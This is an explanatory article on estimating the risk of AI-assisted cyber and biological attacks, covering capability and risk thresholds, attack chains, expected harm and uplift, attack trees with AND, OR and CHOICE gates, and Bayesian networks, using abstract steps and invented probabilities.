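# Attack-tree and Bayesian network models of AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks

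## Attack chains and the risk they are used to estimate

Attack trees and Bayesian networks are tools for estimating how much harm an AI system could add by helping people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. The modeller splits an attack into steps, estimates an attacker's chance of completing each step with and without AI, and combines the estimates into an overall probability of success and an expected annual harm. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades, but quantifying the risk of AI misuse is a new practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents its nine models of cyberattacks as one of the first systematic attempts.

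AI companies test new models for dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software or advising on laboratory work. Attack models are needed to estimate how much more harm to expect if an AI model scores well and attackers can use it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a study finding that an AI system enables a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise an influenza virus, and asks how much more likely this makes a major epidemic. The answer depends not only on the test result but also on how many people would try, what other obstacles they would face and how much harm a successful attack would cause.

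### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company considers extra safety measures necessary. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is the most common kind of threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

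In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The threshold therefore worked as a trigger for precautions, but its definition does not include the number of attackers, the rate of attacks or the amount of damage, so a model could meet it whether losses barely changed or multiplied.

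The cyber threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is much closer to a statement about risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold, one level below Critical, without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states its thresholds mostly as capabilities, but also requires the company to publish Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk.

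Companies have a decent reason to prefer capability thresholds, since a model's abilities are much easier to test than its effect on the world. But these thresholds are a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues list some of the factors they omit, including the number of malicious people, how capable and willing those people are, and how well society has prepared.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another monitoring group saw attacks fall suddenly when a free domain-name service shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email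 was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. These data are old and don't show how attackers use AI in 2026, but they illustrate how a model can be good at one part of an attack without much changing the total harm.

### Attack chains

An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause harm. A simple cyber chain runs from reconnaissance (learning about the target) through exploitation (using a weakness to get in) to impact (the damage itself). A simple biological chain runs from acquisition through production to delivery. Failure at any step ends the attack. Most models have more steps, and at some steps the attacker can choose between several routes. Attack trees represent these choices with gates.

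*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes such chains in the terms of safety engineering. The model's dangerous capability is the hazard, the release of a biological agent is the event, and injury and death are the consequence. An attack chain sets out the steps between hazard and event, which a capability test does not cover.

For cyberattacks, modellers can take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE, which describes it as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is an objective, such as Initial Access (getting into a network) or Lateral Movement (spreading from one machine to others), and a technique is a method of achieving it. Murray and colleagues used a version with 14 tactics. There are now 15, because MITRE split Defense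 Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). In October, MITRE kept the 15 tactics and added, among other campaigns, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

Attackers skip tactics, repeat them and use them in different orders, so Murray and colleagues had to decide for each type of attack which tactics to count as steps in the chain. They left a tactic out if failing at it would not clearly defeat the whole attack. They also had to avoid counting the same difficulty twice. When an attack could not begin without reconnaissance, they sometimes gave reconnaissance a 100% chance of success and accounted for failed reconnaissance by lowering the number of attempts per year. They sometimes dropped Defense Evasion because the estimates for the other steps already reflected whether defenders would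 notice.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

To combine the steps, a modeller needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(B | A) is the chance of B given that A has happened:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating the move for each further event gives the chain rule. For three steps it is:

P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

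In an invented example for the cyber chain above, 80% of attempts get through reconnaissance, 25% of those get through exploitation, and 50% of the attempts that get through both steps end in impact. The probability that an attempt completes the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10. Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 get through the first step, 200 the second and 100 the third.

The rule is exact whether or not the steps influence one another, provided that every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. It is easy to use an unconditional probability by mistake. In the example, 200 of the original 1,000 attempts get through exploitation, so someone could correctly report that exploitation succeeds 20% of the time. But using 0.20 in the formula instead of 0.25 counts the reconnaissance failures twice and lowers the answer to 0.08.

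With a dozen steps, experts estimating the later ones would have to assume success at a long list of earlier steps. Murray and colleagues therefore asked their experts to assume success only at the previous step. This loses nothing if completing a step requires completing all the earlier ones, as it does in a strict chain.

### Expected harm

A probability of success per attempt is still not an amount of harm. Expected harm is harm averaged over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, usually per year. The common formula has four factors:

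expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

If 50 attackers make 20 attempts each per year, each attempt has the 10% chance of success calculated above, and each success costs the victim $200,000, then the expected harm is 50 × 20 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $20 million per year. Some modellers group the factors differently, but the arithmetic is the same. Anterola and colleagues merge attackers and attempts into a single annual volume of attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general version with three terms: how often something sets off the chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results.

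The expected annual harm from a rare disaster can be very different from the harm in a typical year. Righetti estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers, without further help from AI, would cause about 2,000 expected deaths per year. The estimate is based on a 0.15% chance per year of such an epidemic. Almost every year would have no deaths from this cause, but a year with an epidemic could have millions.

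AI can change all four factors. It can bring in attackers who lacked the skill before, automate work so that each of them attacks more often, make individual steps more likely to succeed, and raise the harm per success, for example by letting attackers take on larger and richer victims. A test of skill is most useful for estimating the probability of success and much less useful for estimating how many people would use the tool. For that, Lukošiūtė and Swanda look at attackers' incentives: whether the tool cuts costs, lets one person reach many targets at once, requires little expertise and helps to get past defences.

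Some models vary only some of the factors. In their main cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attacks and, for some types of attack, the probability of success, but hold harm per success fixed. If AI opens up bigger targets, that choice makes the estimate too low. The factors can also affect one another. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate makes an attack more profitable, which may draw in more attackers, so a modeller who adjusts the success rate but not the number of attackers may miss part of the effect.

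### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. Uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers use AI, usually given as a ratio. If the probability of success rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the uplift in that probability is 1.5.

Like the probabilities of success at each step, the ratios by which AI raises them multiply along a chain, so modest help at every step can have a large combined effect. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI makes each of them 1.2 times as likely to succeed. The whole attack is then 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as likely to succeed. A tester who looked at each step separately would see five improvements of 20% and might find none of them alarming.

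Increases in the other factors multiply in as well. In the three-step example, an uplift of 1.2 at each step raises the probabilities to 0.96, 0.30 and 0.60, and their product to 0.173. If the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker also grow by a factor of 1.2, expected harm again rises about 2.5 times:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 |
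| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.173 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $49.8 million |

The contribution of any one step is limited because no probability can exceed 1. A step that attackers already get through 90% of the time can become at most 1.11 times likelier to succeed, while one that they get through 1% of the time could in principle become 100 times likelier. Most of the room for uplift is therefore in the steps that stop most attackers today. For this reason, Murray and colleagues saved their experts' time by not asking for AI-assisted estimates of any step with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

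A ratio also does not show how large the baseline risk is. Righetti estimates that AI systems able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. This is nearly a sevenfold increase, but it is less than one percentage point and amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths per year. Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard needs the number of deaths. Anterola and colleagues accordingly define AI-enabled harm as expected harm with AI minus expected harm at the baseline.

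An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, and baselines vary. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which any AI attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest test problems in their study. For help with novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another company's framework for never defining how much uplift counts as "material". That framework compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, which now include earlier AI models, so the baseline rises with every release. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 15% of the time with last year's model and 18% of the time with this year's. The new model's uplift is 1.8 against the world without AI but only 1.2 against last year's model. A company that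 always compared a new model with the one before it could report a series of small uplifts while the total kept growing.

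## Attack trees: required steps and alternative routes

An attack chain has one route through each step, but attackers often have several. Someone who wants to get into a company's network might try phishing or exploit a flaw in the company's software. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals joined by AND and OR gates. The goal is at the top, and the basic steps, which the modeller does not split further, are at the bottom. An AND gate succeeds only if every branch below it succeeds, while an OR gate succeeds if at least one does. A simple attack chain is therefore an attack tree with a single AND gate.

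### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees grew out of fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a tank bursting, and works backward to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. According to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021), Bell Labs introduced the method in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. NASA then avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

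In 1991 Weiss adapted the idea to computer security as "threat logic trees". Bruce Schneier later made it widely known as the attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the four branches meet at an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which needs an AND gate because the owner must say the combination and the attacker must be listening.

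Schneier first labelled each basic step possible or impossible, then gave each a cost. An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND gate takes the sum of its branches. In his example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead. Looking only at bribery would therefore overestimate the effect of the pay rise.

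Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave the first exact definition of attack trees in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attack as a collection of basic steps that together reach the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it contains. Their example of entering a building contains three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. A modeller could draw these as three separate branches, or as one AND gate that joins "open the door" to a choice of three ways to deal with the lock. Since both trees contain the same attacks, a sound calculation must give the same answer for both.

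Budde and colleagues show that fault trees and basic attack trees have the same mathematics. But the failures in a fault tree are accidental, while an attacker chooses what to try. Engineers can also measure how often a pump breaks down, whereas the probabilities of basic attack steps are very hard to know. Partly for this reason, analysts of attack trees have usually calculated the probability of the single most promising attack, while analysts of fault trees have calculated the total probability that the top event happens. Budde and colleagues give a small tree in which the most promising attack has a probability of 0.35 and the total is 0.455. The total is the relevant figure for estimating harm whenever attackers can try more than one route.

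An event tree runs in the opposite direction from an attack tree. It starts from a first event, such as the theft of a password, and works forward through what could happen next, including whether anyone notices and whether the password still works. Event trees are useful for studying where an incident might lead, while attack trees are useful for studying how an attacker could reach a given goal.

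### AND, OR and CHOICE gates

If the branches below a gate are independent, meaning that success in one does not change the chance of success in another, the rules for probabilities are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An attacker fails at an OR gate only if every branch fails. If the branches are independent, the probability of failure is the product of their failure probabilities, and the probability of success is one minus that product. For two branches with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, this equals p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term is subtracted because adding p₁ and p₂ counts twice the cases where both routes work. Correlated branches need a different calculation, for example when one alert security team makes both routes harder.

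Murray and colleagues use a third gate in their cyber models, which they call CHOICE. Any of the branches would be enough, but the attacker can try only one. Its value depends on how the attacker chooses:

CHOICE: P = q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂ + … + qₙ × pₙ

Here q₁ is the chance that the attacker picks the first branch, and so on. Suppose phishing has a 0.3 chance of success and exploiting a software flaw has a 0.2 chance. An attacker who knows which route is better has a 0.3 chance of getting in, one who tosses a coin has a 0.25 chance, and one who always tries the software flaw, perhaps because it is cheaper, has a 0.2 chance.

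| Gate | What the attacker needs | Value for branches of 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both branches | 0.06 |
| OR | At least one, and can try both | 0.44 |
| CHOICE | One, and can try only one | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The difference between OR and CHOICE is often a matter of cost. Jürgenson and Willemson's *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* criticises an earlier model for assuming that an attacker always picks exactly one branch of an OR gate. In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step has a 0.8 probability of success and expected expenses of 1,100, and a successful attack is worth 10,000. Trying only A and C succeeds with probability 0.64 and brings an expected profit of 4,200. Trying all three raises the probability to 0.768 and the expected profit to 4,380, so a profit-seeking attacker would pay for the backup route. The backup adds 1,280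 to the expected gain before expenses, so it would not be worthwhile if it cost more than that.

AI can therefore raise risk in a way that tests of individual skills would miss. If an AI system makes a second route easy enough to try, an attacker who used to choose one route can attempt both. In the phishing example, this would raise the chance of entry from 0.3 to 0.44, even though neither route has become more likely to work.

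### Calculating a tree from the bottom up

The simplest way to calculate a tree is to start with the basic steps and combine them gate by gate until reaching the top. Suppose an attacker can enter a network by phishing (0.3) or through a software flaw (0.2) and can try both. The attacker must then spread through the network, which succeeds half the time after entry, and finally cause damage, which succeeds 60% of the time after that:

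- Whole attack (AND): 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.6 = **0.132**
  - Entry (OR): 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = **0.44**
    - Phishing: 0.3
    - Software flaw: 0.2
  - Spreading through the network: 0.5
  - Damage: 0.6

Out of 1,000 attempts, 440 get in, 220 spread and 132 end in damage. The calculation assumes the later steps are equally hard whichever way the attacker got in. If a stolen password made spreading much easier than a software flaw did, the modeller would need a separate branch for each way in, with its own later steps.

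### Leaving out a route

If the modeller thinks only of phishing, entry has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.44, and the whole attack comes out at 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, about a third too low. Leaving out a route that could succeed when the others fail always lowers the value of an OR gate. Such omissions also compound along the chain. If the two later steps each had a forgotten second route with a 0.3 chance of working, their true probabilities would be 0.65 and 0.72, and the attack would succeed about 20.6% of the time, more than twice the 9% in the single-route model. The same holds for a biological attack chain in which some steps have alternative routes.

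Leaving out a route has a less predictable effect on uplift. Suppose AI raises the success of the software-flaw route from 0.2 to 0.5 and doesn't change the success of phishing. The probability of entry rises from 0.44 to 0.65, an uplift of 1.48. A modeller who considered only phishing would find no uplift, and one who considered only software flaws would find an uplift of 2.5. Both would underestimate the overall risk, but the second would exaggerate how much AI had changed it.

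Leaving routes out of the model also makes defences look more effective than they are. In the phishing-only model, a perfect defence against phishing brings the risk to zero. In the full tree, the attack still succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, even if attackers put no extra effort into the other route.

A single probability for a step can already include the alternatives, as when experts estimate the chance that an attacker gets in by any available method. The error arises when someone measures or estimates one route and uses the result for the whole step. Anterola and colleagues avoid it in their general cyber model by combining phishing and software flaws with the OR rule. But some of their evidence about AI capability comes from tests on a simulated corporate network with a fixed way in, which makes results comparable between AI models. They point out that the OR rule does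 not apply to success rates measured there. Such a test can measure one route well but underestimate an attacker who is free to look for others.

There is no mechanical check that a tree is complete. Schneier recommended giving it to other people to extend, possibly over several months, and accepted that there was "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Missing routes are probably a bigger problem for attack trees than for fault trees, because the attacker may be searching for a route that nobody has drawn.

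### Sub-goals that appear in two branches

Bottom-up calculation can fail when the same sub-goal appears in more than one branch. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network and open a protected database inside it. A stolen administrator password would do both, and the attacker gets one with probability 0.3. Otherwise the attacker needs one software flaw to get in and a different one to open the database, each with probability 0.2. Bottom-up calculation gives each of the two OR gates the value 0.44 and the AND gate above them 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.194. If the theft and the two flaws are independent, the correct probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.328, because a single stolen password completes both steps.

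This is wrong because the calculation treats the password theft as two independent events. In reality the attacker either has the password or does not. With it, both sub-goals succeed. Without it, both flaws have to work, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The correct answer is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328

The true risk is about 1.7 times the bottom-up figure. The bottom-up figure can also be too high. If two alternative routes both begin with stealing the same password (0.3) and each then needs a further step that works half the time, each route has a probability of 0.15, and the OR rule gives 0.278. But a failed theft blocks both routes, so the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. A shared sub-goal therefore makes the bottom-up figure too low when it is one way to complete each of two required steps, as in the first case, and too high when two alternative routes both require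 it.

Costs have a similar problem. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a tree with the same shape as the database example, in which the shared step costs 2 and is enough for the whole attack. Bottom-up calculation counts that step twice and gives 4. Some measures don't have this problem. Counting a step twice doesn't change the lowest skill level that an attacker needs, because the skill required for an attack depends only on its hardest step.

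The remedy is to solve the tree once assuming the shared step succeeds and once assuming it fails, then weight the two answers by the probabilities of those cases, as in the password calculation. A binary decision diagram does this systematically. It goes through the basic steps one at a time, splits on success and failure, and merges cases that lead to the same remaining problem. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of basic steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding even the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared sub-goals is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large tree. This matters for detailed models of large systems, but it is hardly an obstacle for AI risk models with a dozen or so steps, since 14 steps that each succeed or fail have only 16,384 combinations, which a computer can easily list.

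### Costs, time and defenders

Analysts can use the same tree to answer several questions, because basic steps can carry values other than probabilities. When the values are times, an AND gate takes the sum of its branch times if one person must do the branches in turn, and the longest branch time if the attacker can work on them all at once. Some trees add a sequential AND gate, which requires the steps to succeed in a fixed order.

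*Foundations of attack-defense trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, formally defined attack-defense trees, which also have nodes for the defender's actions. In the worked example, a defender node under phishing might represent a filter that stops half of the phishing attempts that would otherwise succeed. The filter lowers the probability of successful phishing from 0.3 to 0.15 and of entry from 0.44 to 0.32. The probability that the whole attack succeeds falls from 0.132 to 0.096, a reduction of only about 27%. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), counted more than 30 methods that represent attacks and defences as graphs without loops.

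### Should a model describe one typical network?

Murray and colleagues considered building an attack tree for one typical network to represent every network of that kind. They decided against it because a single network would not capture how the effect of AI varies between networks, data on specific network setups are sparse, and a detailed tree would need too many expert estimates. They concluded that attack trees work at the wrong level of detail for their purpose.

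Variation between networks is a good reason not to rely on one attack tree. AI that finds software flaws may add a lot of risk for a company with old, exposed software and very little for one whose main weakness is its staff. But a modeller could build trees for a few kinds of network and weight them by how common each kind is, so the variation is an objection to assuming a typical network more than to using attack trees.

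The shortage of data is a stronger argument for broader steps, and it has a precedent in engineering. The US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises analysts who want to calculate a failure probability to stop at the level of detail for which they can get data. For their baseline estimates, Murray and colleagues could draw on past incidents and industry statistics, which rarely describe individual network setups. Broader steps help less with the AI-assisted estimates, which rest mostly on expert judgement at any level of detail.

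The number of estimates experts must give also limits the size of a tree. One of Murray and colleagues' models has ten factors and covers five levels of AI capability, so each expert has to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, and then revise them in a second round. A tree with 40 basic steps would need 200 estimates for the same five levels. Murray and colleagues also worry about overfitting, where a model has so many adjustable dependencies that the available evidence cannot determine them. Both problems grow with the size of the tree, so they count only against detailed trees.

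In practice, Murray and colleagues used a small attack tree. Their models join MITRE tactics with what amounts to one large AND gate, and they split some tactics into techniques with AND, OR or CHOICE. They mainly gave up the ability to represent routes that bypass a whole tactic. They acknowledge that treating every included tactic as required leaves out steps that help an attacker but are not essential. Suppose such a step works half the time, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time with it and 20% without it. The true probability of success is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, but a model that treats the step as required gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

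## Bayesian networks: adding shared causes and evidence

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables without forming loops, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. It is most useful when several steps of an attack have a common cause. An AI system good enough to help with one step of a cyberattack will often be good enough to help with others, and a plain attack tree cannot represent this dependence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method in the 1980s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, lists medical diagnosis, fault detection and insurance among its later uses.

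### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable is a node. It can be an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the theft of a password, or something with several levels, such as an attacker's skill. An arrow from A to B means that B's probabilities depend on A's state, and A is called a parent of B. A node without parents has a table containing only its own probabilities. Any other node's table has one row of probabilities for each combination of its parents' states. The arrows can't form loops, so following them from a node never leads back to it.

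Together, the tables determine the joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible combination of states:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the chain rule with each variable conditional only on its parents. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with seven yes-or-no variables that describe an attacker's progress through two machines. These have 128 combinations, so a direct list would need 127 probabilities (the 128th follows because they sum to 1). In the network, one variable has no parents, four have one parent and two have two, so 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 17 probabilities are enough.

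Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities the modeller must specify. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct influence on another, and the network's results can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

### From an attack tree to a network

To turn an attack tree into a Bayesian network, the modeller makes every basic step and every gate a node and draws arrows from the branches to their gate. The basic steps keep their probabilities. A gate's table contains only zeros and ones, because the states of its branches settle whether it succeeds:

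| Phishing | Software flaw | P(success) at an OR gate | P(success) at an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | 0 |

If phishing works with probability 0.3 and the software flaw with probability 0.2, the first three rows have probabilities of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.14. They add up to 0.44, the same chance of entry as in the tree.

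The Bayesian network also handles sub-goals that appear in two branches. In the database example, the stolen administrator password becomes a single node with an arrow to each of the two sub-goals. An exact calculation on the network then gives the correct 0.328 instead of the bottom-up figure of 0.194. The tables can also contain values between zero and one. If a successful phishing message gets the attacker into the computer network only 90% of the time, the modeller can write 0.9 in that row.

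### A worked example with one shared cause

Suppose an attack has three required steps, and the help that attackers get from AI is either strong or weak, with probability 0.5 each. "AI help" is the only parent of all three steps:

| Step | P(success) if help is strong | P(success) if help is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

No arrows run between the steps, so they are independent once the level of help is known. The chance of completing all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 with strong help and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024 with weak help. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the total:

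P(success) = 0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.168 + 0.012 = 0.18

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) would have given only 0.12.

The same numbers also work backward, from an outcome to its likely cause. Successful attacks with strong help make up 0.168 of the total 0.18, so:

P(strong | success) = 0.168 / 0.18 ≈ 0.93

Half of all attempts have strong AI help, but 93% of the successful ones do. An investigator who studied only successful attacks could easily overestimate how many attackers have such help.

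Evidence can also arrive partway through an attack. Each completed step makes strong help more likely, which in turn raises the chance that the remaining steps succeed:

| Steps known to have succeeded | P(help is strong) | P(whole attack succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 1 |

An AI company usually has test results long before it has evidence from attacks. A test result can be a risk indicator, a measurable result from which a modeller infers a step's probability. The modeller adds it to the network as a node with an arrow from "AI help". Suppose a model able to give strong help passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a model able to give only weak help passes 20% of the time. A pass raises the probability of strong help from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82, and the attack's probability of success from 0.18 to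 about 0.28. A fail lowers them to about 0.11 and 0.06. Either result changes the estimates for all three steps, including any that the test did not cover.

"AI help" could also have three or five states, and a step could have a state for partial success, such as access to one machine but not the rest of the network. Each extra state adds more probabilities to estimate.

A shared parent also lets a model represent correlation with few values. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current risk models assume independence. With one two-state parent, ten yes-or-no steps need only 21 values, one for the parent and two for each step. This works only if the steps have nothing else in common. An alert security team that makes several steps harder, for example, would need its own node.

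### How tables grow, and the noisy-OR rule

A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ values, one for each row of its probability table. That is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. Five parents with four states each also produce 1,024 rows. Experts could hardly give a considered answer for every row, and most rows would describe situations that nobody has observed.

The noisy-OR rule fills in such a table from one value per parent. Each parent that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every parent that is present fails to produce it:

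P(effect) = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all parents i that are present

For example, an attacker might have a 0.3 chance of entering a company by phishing its staff, a 0.2 chance through an unrepaired software flaw and a 0.1 chance through a leaked password still in use. The chance of entry is 0.3 if only the first weakness is present, 0.44 if the first two are, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496 if all three are. Three values are enough to fill all eight rows of the table, and ten would fill all 1,024 rows for ten parents. The formula looks like the one for an OR gate, but an OR gate's branches are events that have already succeeded or failed, while the parents here are opportunities that may or may not work.

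Modellers often add a "leak" probability to cover success by a route outside the network. This partly accounts for forgotten routes, although someone still has to guess how likely they are.

Noisy-OR cannot represent causes that strengthen each other. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing a step with an AI system alone, 10% with a hired specialist alone, and 60% with both, because the specialist can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for both together, less than a third of the true figure. Such interactions are plausible wherever AI complements human skill, so modellers should be wary of using noisy-OR there just to save work.

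### Bayesian attack graphs

Security researchers were using Bayesian networks well before anyone applied them to AI misuse. They started from attack graphs, which map how an attacker could move through a specific computer network, given its connections and known software flaws. A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities to this map. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, Liu and Man introduced the idea in 2005, and later researchers worked out how to calculate the probability tables and choose countermeasures. Muñoz-González and colleagues use noisy-OR where any one of several preconditions is enough, and multiply the probabilities where the attacker needs all the preconditions.

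A Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, but *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) notes that attack graphs almost always do. For example, an attacker might go from machine A to machine B or from B to A. Modellers often solve this by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained. Returning to a machine then achieves nothing new, so modellers can leave out the arrows that lead back.

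Defenders can use the graph before an attack to find weak points. During an attack, they can enter alerts as evidence and see where the intruder has probably been and may go next, which requires fast calculation. Storing the full joint distribution for 40 yes-or-no nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes, and exact calculation is NP-hard in general. But an algorithm that Muñoz-González and colleagues used, which works on small clusters of nodes, took less than a second on random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each. An earlier method took almost 1,000 seconds. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Lupu, 2016) reports an approximate method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

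Good probabilities were harder to get. Researchers commonly took them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws, though Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that severity is not the chance of successful exploitation. In their example of a small company's network, they had a detailed map and a list of flaws but still had to use a stand-in for the probabilities. They took the part of the score that rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, divided it by ten, and lowered any result of 1.0 to 0.95.

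Their model also assumes that all attackers have the same skill, so it leaves out the kind of shared cause that matters most for AI. They considered giving the attacker's starting node a probability of 0.7 instead of 1, as some earlier researchers had done to represent the attacker's ability or intention. Evidence that the attacker had compromised one machine then raised the probabilities everywhere, even on a path the attacker had not necessarily taken. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this misleading. A defender who already knows that an attacker is present can reasonably fix the node at 1. But if the attacker's ability is uncertain, success in one place is evidence of ability and should raise the estimates elsewhere, as in the three-step example.

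### The Berkeley proposal

In January 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds for AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI companies' cyber thresholds for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs and undefined words such as "meaningful". The paper suggests breaking a threshold into measurable variables and joining these in a network that gives the probability of crossing it.

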